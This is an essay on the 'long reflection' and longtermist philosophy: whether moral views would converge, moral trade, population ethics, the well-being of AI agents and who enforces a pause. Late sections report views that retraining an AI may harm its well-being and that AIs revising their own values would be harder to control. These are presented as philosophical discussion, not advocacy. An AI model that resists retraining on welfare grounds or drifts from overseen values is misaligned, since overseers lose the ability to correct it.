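Even people who get open-ended advice may not take it. Suppose you are buying your partner a birthday present and suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. You would probably still buy the present. Hearing the arguments might not change this, since an argument that would persuade you after a million years of thought may not persuade you in an afternoon. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare presenting such an argument to explaining online privacy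 to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

### Would reflection lead people to the same place?

Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths. Such truths would make people more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but the truth would probably strike most people as strange, and there could be a wide gap between what it requires and what they want. If moral beliefs motivate us by their nature, as some philosophers think, people may prefer not to learn the truth, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. If they don't, people could learn the truth and ignore it, like those who agree that they ought to give but don't. Even if hedonism were true and everyone knew it, many might refuse to become the happiness machines it recommends.

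If there are no objective moral truths, the gap between morality and what people want narrows, but people have less reason to converge. On one such view, the right outcome for me is whatever I would prefer after an ideal process of reflection. To say what makes that process ideal, I have to decide how much weight to give my first intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far I am willing to move from my present self. Someone else could choose differently without being mistaken.

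Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) when discussing the related worry that people may find their idealised selves alien and dislike what those selves suggest. This matters for MacAskill's claim that anyone who doubts that moral facts exist can replace "the correct view" with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. This works for one person who trusts the process, but it doesn't give a whole society a shared answer to wait for.

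Agreeing on a theory of well-being would not settle which experiences to create. Suppose two people are convinced hedonists who want to maximise the total of good experience. They still have to agree on which experiences are best, and which sizes and types of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. There must be a vast range of possible experiences that no human has ever had. If nothing about the experiences themselves shows how good they are, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason for the two hedonists to pick the same ones. The two writers think shared human preferences would not help much, because there are so many possible experiences to choose from.

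How much this disagreement matters depends on how quickly value declines as options get further from the best one. If each hedonist thinks the other's favourite experience is 90 per cent as good as their own, they lose very little even if they never agree. The argument is worrying only if most of the value lies in a narrow range of options. In "No Easy Eutopia", Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it does.

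Convergence is more likely under one version of hedonism, in which goodness is a property of experiences that we detect directly by having them. If that version is true, people who try enough experiences may come to agree about which are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this has some merit but are not confident in it. The best experiences might also be unavailable to us, just as a bat cannot find out what human life is like while remaining a bat.

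These arguments weaken the common hope that humans would converge with each other even if aliens and AIs would not. Human nature seems too vague to lead everyone to the same narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it more likely that either something about the world draws many kinds of beings to the same view or there is almost no convergence. They recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence is possible, partly because much more can be achieved if it is.

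### Trading instead of agreeing

Moorhouse and MacAskill place more hope in partial convergence, where a minority finds the right view and wants to act on it. That minority might get much of what it wants through moral trade, an exchange between people with different moral views that each regards as an improvement. If Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about littering, Bob can start recycling in return for Annie not dropping litter. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way and leave all other galaxies to total utilitarians. Both groups would get a future close to the best they could imagine.

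In the Forethought essay's example about well-being, hedonists care only about bliss and objective list theorists care primarily about wisdom. The two groups might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, without either group having to change its view. Those members' lives would resemble the mixed lives that the engineers' parliament chose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side controls half of all resources and places no value on what the other would do alone. Without a deal, each gets 50 per cent of what it wants. They should build a blissful and wise society everywhere if both think it is 90 per cent as good as their ideal, but keep their halves if they think it is only 40 per cent as good. Now suppose the hedonists control just 1 per cent of resources and the joint society is again 90 per cent as good. The list theorists can already get 99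 per cent of what they want, so they will agree to the joint society on at most a tenth of the resources. The hedonists' share of their ideal then rises from 1 per cent to at most 9 per cent, a large gain that still leaves them without most of what they value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are doubtful about trade between groups that value every extra galaxy as much as the last. A group that needs only one galaxy is easy to satisfy, but these groups always want more. They gain from trade only if a joint project serves both sides well, which is unlikely if each side's ideal use of resources is very specific. Having similar views can make trade harder. Two people who each want the universe to worship a different god have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. The two hedonists who disagree about the best experience are in much the same position.

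Threats are another danger. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. Bob is then worse off than if Alice had never existed, whether or not he gives in. On many views bad things weigh more than good ones, so even a small share of resources used to carry out threats could wipe out most of the future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked deeply into this problem, despite its importance, and are not sure that a legal system to prevent threats would be stable.

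Trade also depends on who has power. If only a few people do, it is less likely that any of them holds the right view. If the majority decides everything, it can ban things that only a minority values. The timing of the bargaining matters too, because people who are not yet rich may settle for comforts that are cheap to provide, whereas very rich people may want ever more galaxies.

### MacAskill's revised estimate

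These arguments changed MacAskill's mind about how good the future is likely to be. In *What We Owe the Future*, he thought that its expected value, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be. According to the Forethought essay, he moved closer to 10 per cent after hearing some of the arguments for convergence and trade, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after analysing them in more depth. These are personal judgements about a very uncertain matter, but the change affects priorities.

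In the introduction to *Better Futures*, MacAskill compares two ways of improving the future. His illustrative figures are an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would add 20 per cent × 10 per cent, or 2 per cent of the best feasible value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80 per cent × 90 per cent, or 72 per cent, which is 36 times as much. If the future were worth only 1 per cent of the best feasible one, it would be 396 times as much. His greater optimism therefore weakens the case for working on the quality of the future, but the case remains strong if such work is feasible, which he considers its least certain part.

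### Would superintelligence make the long reflection unnecessary?

In *AMA Toby Ord*, a 2020 online question session about the book, a reader objected that Ord had put the long reflection at the wrong stage. The reader argued that once we have AI that shares human values, there would be little need for human reflection, and the AI could help us do the rest much faster. Most of the thinking about values would therefore have to happen before such an AI existed.

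The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* accepts the point about speed. Its author, who works at Forethought, expects that AI-assisted reflection might eventually make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand, and so prefers the name "deep reflection". But society would still have to reflect before it transformed the universe. The author also reports that Ord never intended the long reflection as a very exact proposal, which fits the book, where he only guesses at its length.

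A reader commented on the post that every step in a long chain of reasoning might be wrong, and that people catch their mistakes by trying things out. This is a serious problem for a theory of well-being, because even if a society tried different ways of living, a hedonist and an objective list theorist would still disagree about which trial had gone best.

The objection also depends on people handing the question over to an AI. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that leaving problems to an aligned superintelligence would work in many cases but not in all. He expects human decision-making and institutions to lag behind the technology, and governments to adopt AI advice more slowly than companies. An AI might finish its reflection in a week, but people with authority might not act on it for years. In the meantime, other people could make irreversible choices without consulting it.

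Ord's more recent position would leave more time for reflection. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that human-level AI could easily be more than a decade away, and that AI improving itself would probably not set off an explosion in capabilities. He still finds an explosion credible enough to favour a moratorium on superintelligence. A moratorium would give people longer to think about what they want from the future, but without superintelligent help.

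## What is decided while the question stays open

A moratorium, a long reflection or a viatopia would need people to run it. Somebody has to hold back irreversible projects, keep the peace and decide which technologies people may use in the meantime. Critics suspect that these arrangements already favour some answers about what is good. Set out in steps, their charge is:

1. Waiting requires institutions, technology and rules.
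2. Any such arrangements help some theories of the good and hinder others.
3. So people who choose to wait are partly choosing among those theories.

"Theories of the good" covers more than well-being here, since people also disagree about nature, God and how many people there should be. The arrangements affect how people live during the wait, but they matter far more for their influence on the final choice, whose effects would last far longer.

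### Goods that are supposed to suit everyone

MacAskill's list for viatopia includes material abundance, advanced technology and a wide range of possible futures, but not everyone wants these. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that on conservative and religious views, technological progress could continue to unravel virtuous or spiritually enlightened ways of living. Someone who holds such a view may think that a rich, inventive society that debates everything is itself the problem, and is badly placed to find a solution.

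Keeping options open also favors some moral views over others. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, settling other star systems would be a catastrophe however people divided them, and most of the reachable universe should remain a nature preserve forever. A society that keeps settlement possible therefore risks catastrophe on these views. But anyone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock would conclude that a permanent ban wastes most possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that there is often "no safe option", meaning no choice that guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views.

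Institutions can also favour a particular theory of well-being. Some people think that competitive markets, with redistribution and taxes on harmful side effects, could serve as a viatopia because nobody would have to design the future in advance. Economists have proved that markets without failures reach a point where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. But in this theorem, "better off" means getting more of what one prefers. A market could perfectly serve people who most want to count blades of grass, but an objective list theorist would still think their lives were poor.

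The forum post *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* answers a related charge by Émile Torres, that longtermism is committed to settling space and to transhumanism, the project of using technology to transform human beings. Torres cited Bostrom, who treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. According to the post, Bostrom does find a transhumanist future desirable, but Ord's approach does not share this commitment. Supporters of the long reflection want to postpone enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it is over. If humanity then decided never to leave Earth or become posthuman, this would not necessarily count as destroying its potential.

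This is a good answer to the charge that longtermists have already decided what future to aim for. But waiting is still not neutral, since a ban on enhancement suits people who dislike enhancement. The answer also fits Ord's plan better than viatopia, because MacAskill counts technological capability among the things worth having in the meantime. MacAskill could reply that viatopia only has to be better than the alternatives on most views. For example, an environmentalist who dreads space settlement would still prefer a century of debate to an immediate land grab.

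### Commitments about population

MacAskill leaves the theory of well-being open but takes firmer positions on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its well-being is above a certain level, and subtracts value if it is below. If that level is 2, a billion lives at 5 add 3 billion units of value, while a billion lives at 1 subtract 1 billion. The total view would count the lives at 1 as adding 1 billion.

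In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill settles on a "low but positive critical level". He reaches it by hedging, using Greaves and Ord's work on how to act when unsure about population ethics. Plant (2023), reviewing the book, points out that a low critical level makes this view practically identical to the total view. Many philosophers reject the total view because they think it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create new happy people. If they are right, the absence of trillions of happy future people would be no loss in itself, and the case for preventing extinction would be much weaker. Plant complains that MacAskill defends the total view in about four pages and tells his mostly non-philosophical readers that the premises of longtermism are not particularly controversial, but does not object to him taking a side.

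Another objection is that the book's chapter on population does not address whether happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Some philosophers accept an asymmetry on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. The hedging calculation appears to leave such views out, and including them could raise the critical level considerably. MacAskill cites a survey in which people felt as positive about creating a happy person as they did negative about creating an unhappy one. But the same respondents, on average, wanted at least three happy people for every unhappy one before they judged a population better than none.

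MacAskill's critical level cannot be neutral between all theories of well-being. On a view associated with Epicurus, the best state anyone can be in is freedom from everything unpleasant. If that is correct, a new person can at most have nothing wrong with their life, so it is hard to see what creating them would add.

MacAskill has since given suffering more weight. In a footnote to the introduction to *Better Futures*, he reports a draft estimate that, under moral uncertainty, bads such as suffering should count about 4 to 10 times as much as goods such as happiness. If all experiences are equally intense, a weight of 4 means that a future with one-fifth suffering and four-fifths happiness has no net value. At a weight of 10, the same is true of a future with one-eleventh suffering. He still suspects, though he says he is far from certain, that improving good futures is usually a higher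 priority than preventing astronomical suffering, partly because he expects bads to be rarer than missed opportunities.

MacAskill's most detailed commitment is in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft based on work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. It starts with a world of very different people whose lives are all good, though some are slightly better than others. Raising everyone to the level of the best-off person is surely an improvement. Replacing them all with copies of that person then leaves every level of well-being the same. If only levels matter, these last two worlds are equally good, so the world of copies is better than the original, varied one. Digital minds could make this a real choice, and MacAskill thinks variety is better.

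The draft therefore arranges all possible experiences on a landscape, with similar ones close together. A good experience lights up the area around it, but each further experience in the same area adds less light, up to a ceiling. The value of a world is its total positive light minus its total negative light. As an invented example, suppose *x* units of well-being in a region produce *x*/(*x* + 10) units of light. A hundred units of well-being in one region produce about 0.91 units of light, while ten units in each of ten separate regions produce 5 in total.

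On this view, a universe of identical happiness machines would be worth very little compared with what was possible. The draft also counts experiences by default, though other versions could count whole lives or satisfied preferences. And it treats good and bad experiences symmetrically by default, so after enough copies of the same agony, one more makes almost no difference. MacAskill admits that what the view implies about very bad worlds is hard to stomach, and does not ask anyone to believe it outright. (The symmetry need not contradict the estimate of 4 to 10, because that estimate averages over many theories and the draft describes one.)

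Anyone who spends money on preventing extinction must have some view about the value of future people, and a hedged view that they can revise seems better than an unexamined one. But a hedged view still has definite practical implications, and people who follow MacAskill's critical level while the debate about population ethics continues will act much as they would if the total view had been accepted.

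### When an AI has preferences but no feelings

A philosopher who reviewed *The Precipice* objected that some of the work Ord leaves for the long reflection is urgent, because ethics affects which dangers to tackle first. People who accept the asymmetry about miserable and happy lives could think a peaceful extinction acceptable and a permanent dystopia terrible. They would put more effort into risks that could end in dystopia, such as AI. Ord answers that humanity should keep its options open, since it could still choose to die out later. The reviewer pointed out that survivors might instead get trapped in a terrible future without that choice.

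Theories of well-being also differ in what they imply about AI systems that companies are already building. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a memory, goals and a way to plan. Their main example is a group of agents that researchers placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they wanted and used their suggestions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on most theories of desire, the agent really did want the party, because a stored goal guided its plans and actions.

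Suppose that such an agent has desires but no conscious experience. The table shows whether things can go well or badly for it.

| Theory | Can the agent have well-being? |
|---|---|
| Hedonism, if pleasure is a feeling | No |
| Hedonism, if being pleased that something is so is enough | Possibly |
| Preference satisfaction | Yes, if the relevant desires do not require consciousness |
| Objective list | Yes, if it can have listed goods such as knowledge or achievement |
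| Any theory, if consciousness is a further requirement | No |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the further requirement of consciousness. They imagine a being that behaves exactly like a human but experiences nothing, then give it a single, constant experience of a plain white field. This makes it conscious, but the change seems too trivial to make its friendships and achievements start to count. They conclude that consciousness matters only through particular goods, such as pleasure. Someone who accepts the requirement could answer that consciousness may be necessary without being enough.

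The engineers described earlier had 0.40 credence in hedonism, 0.35 in the preference theory and 0.25 in the objective list theory. If they think pleasure is a feeling the agent lacks, but that it would have well-being under both of the other theories, they should give it a 0.60 probability of having well-being. If they also think there is an even chance that well-being also requires consciousness, whichever theory is true, the probability falls to 0.30, which is still high for a company that runs millions of agents.

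Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think this uncertainty may be permanent, and recommend extreme caution. In their view, it would be wrong to lower an AI's well-being without a benefit that makes up for it. But the theories also disagree about what lowers it. If a company retrains an ambitious agent to want something easy, the agent may do better on the preference theory, while an objective list theorist might regret the lost achievements.

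Hedging works well for small precautions, such as letting an AI shut itself down if it asks. It helps less in deciding whether companies may own AIs at all. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill predicts that companies will train their AIs not to demand rights, so that the companies can keep owning them. On the preference theory, this training would change the moral facts as well as hide them, because an AI that truly does not want to own itself may lose nothing by being property. Companies would then partly determine whether ownership harms AIs by choosing what AIs want.

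### How AI advisers answer moral questions

AI companies also influence what people will think about well-being, because many people now ask AIs moral questions. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, define an AI's character as the stable dispositions that shape how it handles ethically significant situations. They compare AI companies to an employer choosing the future workforce for all of humanity, from a much wider range of personalities than exists among humans. They expect AI character to change, among other things, how people reflect. An AI might encourage its users to examine their values, or help them settle into one narrow worldview.

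In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described four ways an AI could respond to someone with an ethical question. It could call the matter a personal opinion and tell the user to look into their heart, decline to advise, set out the arguments other people have made, or help the user work through their own. MacAskill thinks customers would be about equally happy with any of these, but that the different answers could lead people to quite different views.

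Suppose a user asks whether to leave a difficult, worthwhile job for a pleasant and undemanding one. The answer "Do what feels right to you" is less neutral than it sounds, because it treats the user's present wants as decisive, which most objective list theorists and many hedonists would dispute. Setting out the arguments is fairer to all three theories, but it still assumes that the question is open to argument, and a user whose religion already settles it may not welcome that.

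Competition is the main reason to doubt that any of this matters. Companies have to build what customers, governments and armies want, and users can often instruct an AI to behave differently or retrain it. MacAskill and Davidson accept that this considerably narrows the range of characters an AI could have, but they think more than one remains possible. Customers will not switch products just because an AI's encouragement to reflect is mildly annoying. People's expectations are also still forming, so early products may determine whether the public sees AI as a tool that obeys or as an adviser with scruples.

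MacAskill would like AIs to be uncertain about morality and motivated to find out what is good, partly because an AI can use a flawed method of reflection to improve that method, but would tend to preserve flawed values. He thinks companies are unlikely to build such AIs because they will want predictable, uncontroversial moral judgements that stay close to the status quo, and because an AI that revises its own values could be harder to control. If he is right, the AIs that most people consult for advice will not be designed for the open-minded inquiry that the long reflection needs.

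In the interview, Rob Wiblin raised the opposite worry, that it is disturbing for an AI to try to improve its users' values, especially if its makers have a philosophy the users reject. MacAskill wants any such influence to be broad and uncontroversial, and thinks it would be a mistake for an AI to announce that Kant was right. He also favours several AI characters rather than one, which would limit the power of any single company. He proposes an independent agency that rates AIs on whether they help users form accurate beliefs and make good decisions. The agency could check an AI's facts and reasoning without a theory of well-being, but it would need one to judge whether the user had decided well about the pleasant job.

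### Who enforces the wait

A society that agrees to wait must deal with the people who refuse. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Against Longtermism*, a blog post written after reading *The Precipice*, argues that cautious societies are easy to exploit. Selfish groups could leave the sacrifices to others and profit from a technology with, say, a one in 1,000 chance each year of destroying humanity. At that rate, the chance of surviving a thousand-year reflection would be only 37 per cent. Suppressing these groups "might require warlike force", with the risks of war, or a contest of deception that the cautious side could lose.

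Schwitzgebel criticises Ord's hope for lasting existential security, but the problem is at least as bad for the long reflection, which requires preventing irreversible projects as well as dangerous ones. An authority strong enough to stop every unauthorised spacecraft would also be strong enough to impose its own idea of the good. People who feared that would have a reason to oppose the long reflection, even if they had no settled view about well-being.

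MacAskill's best answer is to make the important rules explicitly temporary. A new law or institution would expire after about 20 years, or after a certain amount of computation, unless people voted to renew it. Thomas Jefferson argued to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. Starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

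MacAskill thinks this approach is especially suitable for decisions about the rights of AIs and the use of resources in space, where nobody yet knows enough to decide well. It reduces the risk that whoever oversees the delay will rule permanently, provided they give up power when the term ends. Someone would still have to enforce the rules until they expire.

Much also depends on what happens if people fail to agree on a renewal. If a 20-year ban on settling other star systems expired, the first probes could leave the next day, and whoever sent them might keep what they reached forever. It might be safer to let the ban continue until countries agree to lift it, but then a single country that preferred an empty universe could keep it in place indefinitely. Giving AIs voting rights for 20 years raises a different problem, because digital minds could outnumber humans long before the rights expired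 and would then decide for themselves whether to renew them.
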